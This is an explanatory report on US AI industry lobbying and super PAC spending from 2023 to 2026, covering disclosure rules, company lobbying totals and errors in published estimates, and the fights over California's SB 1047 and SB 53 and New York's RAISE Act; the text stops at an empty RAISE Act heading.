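# AI industry lobbying and super PAC spending in the United States, 2023 to 2025

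## Lobbying, super PACs and the AI bills at stake

AI companies and their investors try to shape American law by paying for lobbyists and election advertising. At the start of 2023, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no presence in Washington. By the end of 2025, AI developers and their investors were spending millions of dollars a year on federal lobbying and had pledged more than $100 million to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Contributions kept growing, and AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and secretive nonprofits ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center campaigns for tighter limits on political money.

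Much of this spending concerned a few bills. By the end of 2025 Congress had passed no broad law on AI safety, and some states, especially California and New York, had begun writing their own. Leading the Future, the largest of the new super PAC networks, wants light regulation and a single national rule. Its first target was a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law. How much outsiders can learn about such spending depends on how the money is routed.

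### What a lobbying report contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers attempts to influence Congress and senior officials of the executive branch. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one paid contact with such officials for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A company that employs a lobbyist must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These dollar thresholds apply from January 2025 until 2029.

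Any company with a serious Washington office will quickly pass the $16,000 threshold. The 20 percent test leaves more room to avoid registering. In one of the Clerk's examples, a law firm has one lawyer who meets officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, and another who spends 25 percent but never meets an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, whatever the fee.

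Registered companies file a lobbying report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Each report gives a single good-faith estimate of lobbying income or spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A company's figure includes staff time, overheads, fees to outside lobbying firms and the share of its trade-association dues that pays for lobbying. It also includes airfare and part of the chief executive's salary if the executive flies in to meet an official. Outside firms report their income from the same company separately, so adding their figures to the company's total counts those fees twice.

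The filer then names its lobbyists, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and the subjects they raised. It picks each subject from a fixed list of codes, such as taxes or trade, and describes the specific issue in a free-text field. Because the list has no code for AI, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched the text of the filings for "artificial intelligence" and related terms. It warns that any such search undercounts, because a company that lobbied on data centres may have written only "energy infrastructure".

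The quarterly reports have important gaps. They give one total for all of a company's lobbying, so a company that spent $3 million and listed AI beside taxes and patents may have spent nearly all of it on AI or hardly any. Companies list subjects and bill numbers but not their positions, so a bill's supporters and opponents can file identical entries. The Act's definition of lobbying excludes state lobbying, which California and New York track in their own registers, and most public relations work. In an example from the Clerk, a company that wants a new road hires one firm to help write the lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company includes the cost of the plan in its total but not the media fees.

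Comparing companies' lobbying totals is risky because the Act lets a company use the tax code's definition of lobbying instead of the Act's own, and the tax code's definition includes state lobbying and appeals to the public. A company that chooses it may not subtract those costs. Two totals of $1 million can therefore cover different activities, and a reader has to check which method each filer used. Other kinds of influence are not reported on the form under any method. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. A former federal energy regulator's consulting firm represents the group inside PJM, the organisation that runs the electricity market across all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC.

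Within those limits, the figures are fairly reliable. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the yearly audit by Congress's auditors, checked a random sample of 101 lobbying reports and estimated that filers could document their income or expenses in 94 percent of cases. About 2 percent of those were off by $10,000 or more. But the auditors do not look for organisations that should have registered and never did, and enforcement against late filers is slow. The federal prosecutors' office in Washington received 12,391 referrals for missing reports covering the filing years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 filers had complied in only about 46 percent of them.

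### PACs, super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups

Election money falls under separate laws and a separate regulator, the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A company may not give its own money to a federal candidate. It may set up an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which collects donations and passes them on to candidates, but FEC rules allow the PAC to ask for donations only from people associated with the company. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists a maximum of $5,000 a year from an individual to a PAC and $5,000 per election from an established PAC to a candidate, with the primary and general elections counted separately.

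Super PACs exist because of two court rulings in 2010. The Supreme Court had long allowed limits on gifts to candidates because a donor might be buying a favour. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, on 21 January 2010, it ruled that the government had no sufficient reason to forbid corporations to make independent expenditures, meaning spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate without coordination with any campaign. According to the FEC summary of the case, the Court reasoned that such spending does not give rise to corruption or the appearance of it. The ruling left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place.

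On 26 March, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the $5,000 limit on gifts to groups that only spend independently (FEC, 2010). It reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to these groups. The case concerned gifts from individuals, and in July the FEC extended the result to companies and unions. Both courts upheld disclosure requirements. A super PAC must register within ten days of passing $1,000 in receipts or spending, and must report its donors.

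The legal case for super PACs rests on their independence from candidates and on a narrow definition of corruption. The Campaign Legal Center argues that a super PAC's presence or absence can decide who is able to run a viable campaign and which bills the winner later supports, even without a bargain between donor and candidate. That is plausible, but the Supreme Court has ruled that this kind of influence cannot justify limits. It confirmed this on 30 June 2026 in *NRSC v. FEC*, when it struck down the caps on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now accepts limits only if they target the exchange of money for official action. A legislator who drops a bill for fear of a super PAC's advertisements has made no such exchange. The law firm Covington's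 *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that the ruling did not change the limits on company PACs and individuals, or the freedom of corporations to fund outside groups.

A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit whose official purpose is social welfare. It may lobby without limit, and the IRS, the federal tax agency, allows it some political work as long as that is not its primary activity. PBS's *The Rules That Govern 501(c)(4)s* explains that regulators never defined how they would measure this. Many lawyers advise their clients to keep political work below half of total spending. Because its stated purpose is social welfare, the group falls outside the FEC's usual definition of a political committee and does not have to name its donors, which is why the term "dark money" is used.

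| | Ordinary PAC | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may give | Individuals; a company's PAC may ask only its own people | Individuals, companies, unions, other PACs | Individuals, companies, other groups |
| How much | $5,000 a year per person | No limit | No limit |
| What the public learns | Donors, and gifts to each candidate | Donors, and spending for or against each candidate | Yearly totals; generally no donors |
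| What the money may do | Go to candidates, within limits | Pay for independent expenditures; no gifts to candidates, no coordination with them | Lobby freely; do election work if that is not the primary activity |

### Where $10 million would show up

Suppose an AI company had $10 million to spend in 2025 opposing a state safety bill and its sponsor, who is running for Congress.

A company cannot practically spend $10 million through an ordinary PAC. It cannot contribute its own money to the PAC, and raising that much from staff would take 2,000 people giving the maximum. Giving the money to candidates would be as hard. The PAC can give each candidate $5,000 for the primary and $5,000 for the general election, so it would need 1,000 candidates. The two main parties had at most about 940 nominees for the roughly 470 seats in Congress on the ballot in 2026.

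If the company spent the whole $10 million evenly on federal lobbying, it would file four reports of $2.5 million each. The reports would name the lobbyists and list "artificial intelligence" among the subjects, but they would not show how much of the money concerned AI or which side the company took. If the company then moved $4 million of the budget to lobbyists in New York's state capital and to television advertisements asking voters to call their representatives, its federal total under the Act's method would drop to $6 million, although the campaign would be as large as before.

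A super PAC could take the $10 million in one cheque. Its filings would show the company's name, the date and the amount, and later each purchase of advertising and the candidate it supported or opposed. This is the most open of the routes, but disclosure can be late or incomplete. In a year without a general election for Congress, a committee may file only twice, so a gift made in August 2025 could stay undisclosed until the end of January 2026. The named donor may also be a shell company. According to Super Lawyers' *How To Form a Super PAC*, a guide for the general public, a limited liability company can give in its own name, which often hides the person behind it. The advertisements also don't have to mention AI.

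If the company gave to a 501(c)(4) group, its name would probably never become public. The group files a yearly return, often many months after the year ends, showing what it raised and what it spent on politics. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* confirms that the group does not have to publish its donors' names. By the lawyers' rule of thumb, the group could spend a little under $5 million on election work and the rest on lobbying and issue advertisements. It could also pass some of the money to a super PAC, whose report would then list the group as the donor and normally would not name the company.

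The FEC has been unable to enforce these rules for as long as the AI super PACs have existed. It has six seats and needs four members to act, but by October 2026 it had only two, CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026). As of 2 December 2026, it had lacked a quorum for 19 months, the longest such gap in half a century, according to Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), which quoted the *New York Times*. The gap therefore began in about May 2025, three months before Leading the Future launched. Committees kept filing reports, so their donors are on record, but the commission could not have ruled on a complaint that a super PAC had coordinated with a campaign.

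### The bills

The state AI safety bills set requirements, such as safety plans and incident reports, for developers of the most capable models. The 2025 federal measures aimed at preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject.

The first bill at stake was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, under heavy pressure from the industry.

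The first federal response to state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them, which the House of Representatives passed on 22 May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause to tie it to federal broadband money, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state Assembly. That version required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

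On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law without the earlier bill's shutdown and audit duties. Large developers must publish their safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They may not punish employees who raise safety concerns.

After Congress refused to preempt state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. His order of 11 December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states, and called for a draft preemption law. Tanglis and O'Grady describe it as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. That is a fair description of its aim, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself,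 so preemption on that scale still needed a vote in Congress. Later that month Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it closer to SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline.

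## How much AI companies spent on federal lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about half a million dollars on federal lobbying in 2023 and $6.1 million in 2025. Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025. These totals come from lobbying reports and are fairly reliable. Estimates of how much lobbying concerned AI, and how fast it grew, are much less reliable, and some published estimates are wrong.

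### Spending by company

No single count covers all the main companies for all three years. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) has 2023 and 2024 figures for the large technology companies and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. For 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Bloomberg's totals for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the industry's influence, has the figures for OpenAI in 2025 and for the chipmaker Nvidia. Legilist, a website that lists lobbying filings, has Anthropic's own reports for 2024 and 2025.

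| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.29 |
| Amazon | 17.8 | 17.6 | 17.89 |
| Alphabet (narrow count) | 12.0 | 12.1 | 13.10 |
| Microsoft | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.36 |
| Nvidia | 0.60 at most | 0.64 | 4.95 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 to 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.13 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 (one quarter) | 1.76 | 2.99 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 0.95 | 1.7 | more than 1.7 |

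Most of the large companies barely changed their lobbying budgets between 2023 and 2025. Amazon and Microsoft spent about as much in 2025 as in 2023, and Google spent 9 percent more. Amazon's small rise in 2025 results from combining two counts, and its spending fell slightly in Bloomberg's own series. Meta was the exception, raising its annual spending by $7 million, and by 2025 it was spending more than any other company in any industry. Nvidia's spending grew nearly eightfold in one year.

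The table gives a maximum for Nvidia in 2023 and a minimum for Andreessen Horowitz in 2025. Issue One counts $6.19 million for Nvidia from December 2022 to the end of 2025, which leaves $600,000 for the 13 months before 2024. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Andreessen Horowitz's spending increased in 2025 but gives no amount. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that the firm paid outside lobbyists $1 million that year, more than three times as much as in 2024, but those fees are only part of its spending.

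### Why sources disagree

OpenAI's $260,000 for 2023 covers only the last quarter of the year. Issue One dates the company's first federal lobbyists to November 2023, and Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an unsigned web page listing the company's filings, has no earlier report. Comparing that quarter with all of 2024 gives growth of 577 percent. A fairer comparison, between the fourth quarters of both years, shows that spending almost doubled, from $260,000 to $510,000.

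OpenAI reported spending $5.01 million on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025, and the Revolving Door Project gives the same figure. Some sources give higher totals because they add the income that outside lobbying firms reported from OpenAI, which the company's own total already includes. Ithildin, for example, adds $1.94 million from three outside firms and gets $6.95 million. A figure above $260,000 for OpenAI's 2023 spending probably also counts these fees twice.

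OpenAI spent $1.18 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. It reported $560,000 for the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $620,000 for the second, according to Ithildin. These figures match its annual total of $2.99 million once the last two quarters are added, which Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) lists as $920,000 and $890,000. Published counts can also differ slightly because companies amend their filings. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and later corrected it to $920,000.

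Anthropic's 2023 figure is less certain. Legilist lists no report by the company before the first quarter of 2024, when it spent $100,000, so estimates for 2023 seem to rest on what outside firms said Anthropic paid them. Press reports give $280,000, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $210,000. The figures may cover different firms, or the same firms before and after amendments to their filings. Using outside firms' income is reasonable for a year in which the company filed nothing, because there is no company total that could already include those payments.

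Counting payments to outside firms is not reasonable for later years, but the Examiner appears to have continued doing it. Its total for Anthropic since 2023 is just over $5.1 million. Anthropic's own reports for 2024 and 2025, plus the Examiner's $210,000 for 2023, come to $4.06 million, about $1.04 million less. The article also says Anthropic paid three outside firms a total of nearly $1.25 million. Subtracting the $210,000 for 2023 leaves about $1.04 million, which almost exactly matches the difference.

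According to the same article, Anthropic's spending rose 511 percent over President Trump's second term, but the baseline for that figure is the first quarter of 2024, ten months before the term began. Anthropic's reports show a 133 percent rise during 2025, from $360,000 in the first quarter to $840,000 in the fourth.

Totals for Alphabet differ because sources disagree about which companies to include. Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube (Fortune, 2026). For 2025, Issue One reports $16.62 million and Bloomberg $13.10 million, a difference of $3.5 million, which is more than OpenAI spent that year. Issue One also has a higher figure for Microsoft, $10.1 million against $9.36 million. It may be counting subsidiaries there too, though it doesn't say. Either method can show a trend if every year's figure comes from the same source.

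PowerMap (2026), another unsigned website, mistakenly lists the 2025 totals for Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft under 2024. This makes it appear that Meta's spending grew 37 percent in 2024, when it grew 25 percent.

### Spending in 2026

Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.97 million in the second, passing its total for all of 2025 by the end of June. OpenAI spent about $1 million and then $1.2 million, its highest quarterly total up to then, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported that Anthropic was by then spending more than Nvidia, which had cut back to $1.25 million, and almost as much as the software company Oracle. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin spent $4.18 million, more than twice as much as Anthropic.

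AI companies' lobbying spending jumped again in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, describes a spike as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta remained the largest spender among the big technology companies, at $5.9 million. But Meta spent about $19 million in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than in the same months of 2025.

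Companies also lobby through trade associations. The Data Center Coalition spent $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $420,000 in the same quarter of 2026. Issue One (2026) put the combined spending of 11 technology companies and their leading trade associations at $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, up 10 percent from a year earlier. That total counts some association dues twice, and the page's subheading mislabels it as spending for April to June.

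### How many lobbyists work on AI

Counting lobbyists avoids some of the problems with measuring spending. Public Citizen's study is the most detailed attempt. Tanglis and O'Grady searched House filings from 2020 through 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They counted a lobbyist once for each year in which at least one report connected that person to any of these subjects. About 90 percent of the lobbyists they found for 2025 matched on "artificial intelligence" or a variation of it, so the other two subjects added few lobbyists to that year's count.

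| | Lobbyists reporting AI issues | All federal lobbyists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11,530 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 12,189 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 12,663 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 12,913 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 13,028 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 13,699 | 26% |

The number of AI lobbyists was flat until 2022 and jumped in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It rose by 2,238 between 2022 and 2025, while the total number of lobbyists grew by only 1,036. Many of the new AI lobbyists must therefore have been either existing lobbyists who added AI to their work or replacements for people who left. In this count, a lobbyist who raised AI once during a year of work on hospital payments counts the same as one who worked only on AI.

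Tanglis and O'Grady also counted pairs of lobbyists and clients, so someone who lobbied on AI for five clients counts five times. Pairs rose 265 percent, from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, while the number of individual lobbyists rose 168 percent. The average AI lobbyist had about 1.3 AI clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025. Counting pairs measures demand better than counting lobbyists, but it doesn't show how much work anyone did. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 and ranked above Google, which had 45. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in the published list, which stops at 28.

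Most of the organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025 were not technology companies. More than 1,000 organisations reported lobbying on AI issues that year, up from just over 300 in 2022, and only 200 of them were software and services companies. The others included the American Hospital Association, the drug industry's trade group PhRMA, and Walmart. The study's categories slightly understate the technology industry's share, since they place Meta and Google under media and Andreessen Horowitz under financial services. But counting every media and financial organisation as a technology company would raise the total to only 312.

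The same finding is less certain when it is based on lobbyist-client pairs. Tanglis and O'Grady say that software companies accounted for 30 percent of all AI lobbyists, but by their own count these companies accounted for 1,448 of 6,110 pairs, or 24 percent. They seem to have divided by the 5,016 pairs with corporate clients, which gives 29 percent. Adding the media and financial groups would raise the technology share of corporate pairs to 45 percent, and adding chip and hardware makers would raise it further. Technology companies may well account for half of corporate AI lobbying on this measure.

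The client list is broad because companies in finance, health care, transport and defence suddenly had to take a position on AI, according to the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026). Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client" because every client now has AI in its business. Some clients oppose the AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection for its members' music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The figure of 3,570 therefore isn't a count of lobbyists working for OpenAI and its peers, although corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairs.

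Public Citizen's figures for data centres also contain a slip. According to the study, the number of lobbyists naming data centres grew 449 percent, from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025, but 449 percent growth from 68 would give about 373. If the count did pass 400, it grew at least 488 percent, which fits the "nearly 500 percent" in the study's summary.

### Growth rates and totals that mislead

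The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled from 2022 to 2023, then grew much more slowly in 2024. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reported a rise from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. Later counts for 2023 vary slightly. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, searched the filings and found 460 (*AI Lobby Expands*, 2024). Press reports the next year hid the slowdown by describing a rise from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024 as an increase of 141 percent. The increase was 41 percent, and the error apparently came from giving the 2024 count as a percentage of the 2023 count without subtracting 100.

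A similar problem affects Axios' headline that technology companies spent $85.6 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $68 million in 2023. Axios appears to have compared nine companies with five. The article's 2024 figures for nine companies add up to almost exactly $85.6 million, but the $68 million for 2023 matches the total for only the five largest: Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Apple. All nine spent $78.5 million in 2023, so their spending grew by about 9 percent, not the 26 percent that the headline numbers imply.

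The startups' spending also grew from a low base, so large percentage increases amounted to relatively little money. OpenAI's spending rose by 577 percent in 2024, or $1.5 million, while Meta's rose by 25 percent, or $4.9 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere together spent $2.71 million that year, against $61.5 million for larger technology firms. OpenAI also started with few lobbyists, going from three in 2023 to 18 in 2024, according to an OpenSecrets newsletter. The newsletter calls this a nearly sevenfold increase, which matches the growth in OpenAI's spending, but the number of lobbyists grew sixfold.

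The startups' totals are a much better guide to AI lobbying than Meta's. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 gives a single total of $890,000, with entries under three subject codes. All three entries list artificial intelligence first, followed by related matters such as copyright, cloud computing and cybersecurity, so it is reasonable to treat nearly all of that money as AI lobbying.

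Meta's reports for the same quarter covered children's online safety as well as AI regulation and chip exports. *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) noted that the large companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes and trade. Since the reports don't divide spending by subject, the share of Meta's $26.3 million that concerned AI is unknown.

Bloomberg Government estimated the money more directly, finding that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. The method overcounts some spending because it includes the whole fee when a filing mentions AI among several issues, and its search terms included "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". But it leaves out the reports that companies file for themselves, where most of Meta's and OpenAI's spending appears.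 It also misses firms that advise on AI policy without registering as lobbyists for the client. For example, TurbineOne, a defence AI company, works on its AI messaging with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate, which isn't registered to lobby for it, so those fees never become public.

Rankings of lobbying spending look odd when they leave out companies' own reports. Bloomberg Government notes that the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which represents songwriters and music publishers, paid more to registered lobbyists than Apple or Anthropic did. That comparison can only cover fees paid to outside lobbying firms. Apple reported spending $2.5 million and $2.7 million in the last two quarters of 2025 alone, apparently mostly on its own staff.

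The 2025 figures give little support for treating a company's total lobbying spending as a measure of its effort on a particular bill. Minkin (2025), in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, counted more than $36 million in spending by eight technology companies in the first half of the year, while Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws. Issue One's total for eight such companies over the full year was $71 million. If they were the same eight, they spent about $35 million in the second half, after the Senate had removed the moratorium. OpenAI and Anthropic increased their combined spending from $2.46 million in the first half to $3.66 million in the second.

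## What the companies lobbied for

The companies' federal lobbying reports for 2025 list chip exports, copyright, energy and children's online safety as well as the safety bills. The reports don't state the companies' positions, so letters to legislators, public submissions and successive drafts of the bills are better evidence of what each company wanted. These documents show that companies won important changes to state safety bills but lost the vote in Congress that they most wanted to win.

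### Issues in the 2025 reports

The table compares one quarterly report from each of four companies: Meta's for the second quarter of 2025 and the others' for the fourth.

| | AI rules | Chip exports | Copyright | Energy and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Artificial intelligence", no bill named | Not listed | Listed | Cloud computing and infrastructure |
| Anthropic | AI safety and governance | GAIN AI Act, AI Diffusion Rule | Listed | SPEED Act, AI infrastructure |
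| Meta | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, RISE Act | Export controls | Copyright piracy, NO FAKES Act | Renewable energy |
| Nvidia | AI in general | Chip Security Act, annual defence bill | Not listed | Energy |

OpenAI gave the least detail, describing a quarter's lobbying of the White House, Congress and two departments in a few general terms. Meta's report lists about a dozen bills, most of them unrelated to AI developers' safety duties. Two are more closely related. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report AI dangers, and the RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits if they publish technical information about their models.

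Meta also listed H.R. 1, the budget bill that included the moratorium on state AI laws, without saying which provisions it had discussed. H.R. 1 was mainly a tax and spending bill, so the entry alone doesn't show that Meta lobbied on the moratorium. Anthropic did specify the bill's AI provisions. Anthropic opposed the moratorium and Meta's lobbyists supported it, but neither company's entry includes its position.

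Andreessen Horowitz spent $6.24 million on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025 on AI, digital assets and other issues, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen*, a critical profile of the firm's co-founder. Some of this lobbying was at the health department, which oversees rules for medical software. Perault and McCune (2025), the firm's heads of AI policy and government affairs, argue in the podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. That position rules out most state AI safety bills, because they impose duties on developers before anyone has misused a model.

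Government contracts hardly appear in the four reports. Nvidia contacted the Defense Department about chip design and AI, and may have discussed sales. But in early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. Its report for that quarter listed defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", according to Axios.

### Chip exports

AI companies disagree about chip exports. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on what reaches China. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of policy, Jack Clark, went to Washington to ask for export controls and national transparency rules, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI’s economic impact* (2025). Anthropic had also hired Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser. He was one of the main designers of the AI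 Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports country by country, and he opposed the Trump administration's plan to send large numbers of chips to the Gulf, according to Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*. Anthropic still listed the Diffusion Rule in its lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025, months after the administration announced it was rescinding it.

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Nvidia opposed it and tripled its quarterly lobbying spending to $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, Axios reported. In December, congressional negotiators left the measure out of the annual defence bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* credits the company in its headline but also notes that the White House opposed the measure.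 Nvidia's lobbying may have persuaded the White House to oppose it, or the administration may have done so independently, since it was already loosening export limits.

### Requests for the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, found that the submissions converged on energy and infrastructure, preemption of state laws, export controls, wider use of AI, national security and copyright.

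In its submission (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for developers working voluntarily with the federal government. It also asked the government to keep developers free to train models on copyrighted material and to help with building data centres. Fortune (2025) contrasted the request for relief from state bills with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's many earlier calls for regulation. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant federal regulation, but a voluntary partnership is much weaker than the licensing agency he had suggested to the Senate in 2023.

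Google also asked for preemption and room to train on copyrighted work. Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks, tighten chip controls and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, but it did not ask for preemption. All three companies wanted more electricity. In October 2025, OpenAI urged the White House science office to support 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year and extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres (OpenAI, 2025).

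The plan, which the White House published in July 2025, gave the companies part of what they had asked for. It promised faster permits for data centres and proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, but it left out copyright. The submissions probably had little influence on these choices, because OpenAI was fitting its requests to a policy that already existed. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, seven weeks before OpenAI wrote, and Lehane's letter opens by quoting one of Trump's orders.

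### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. OpenAI argued that AI safety rules should come from the federal government. Meta and others warned that the bill would hold developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, responsible for what others did with them. Andreessen Horowitz paid a Sacramento firm $129,750 to lobby against the bill, according to the Revolving Door Project, and also campaigned publicly. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* (2025) describes that campaign as full of false and misleading claims. One was that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. The bill's criminal penalty was for perjury, which meant knowingly lying to the state.

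In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if it were amended to bar the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned agency for frontier models. In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that met much of this request. They removed the attorney general's power to seek damages before a catastrophe, though courts could still order a company to stop dangerous conduct. They also dropped the new agency and the perjury penalty, required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety, and protected people who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model.

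This is the clearest case of a company influencing one of these bills. Anthropic requested specific changes in writing, the text changed to match many of them within weeks, and Wiener publicly credited the company's proposals. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The other large opponents did not change sides. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his company xAI.

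Before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, several California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. His veto message likewise called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites both statements and argues that demanding such evidence before regulating can be self-defeating, because developers hold much of it and only regulation would make them disclose it. The paper also compares these demands to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, but cautions that the people who make them are a varied group with different motives.

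Newsom's other reasons only partly match the industry's. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, which resembles Andreessen Horowitz's case for regulating uses. But Newsom also objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. That is an argument for regulating more developers, which no opponent in the industry wanted. The heavy lobbying may well have led to the veto, but the veto message doesn't prove it.

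After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and co-founded World Labs, an AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The group nevertheless recommended transparency rules, and Wiener built SB 53 around them. In September 2025, the legislature removed the bill's requirement for independent audits, which technology companies had fought in earlier bills. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that month. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed European or federal commitments instead.

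The Revolving Door Project reports that Andreessen Horowitz has paid the same Sacramento lobbyists $360,000 since the start of 2025, partly to oppose SB 53 and AB 1064, a bill on children's use of AI. Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed AB 1064 within weeks of each other. The veto alone does not show that the lobbying worked, because the same client and lobbyists failed to stop SB 53.

### The RAISE Act in New York

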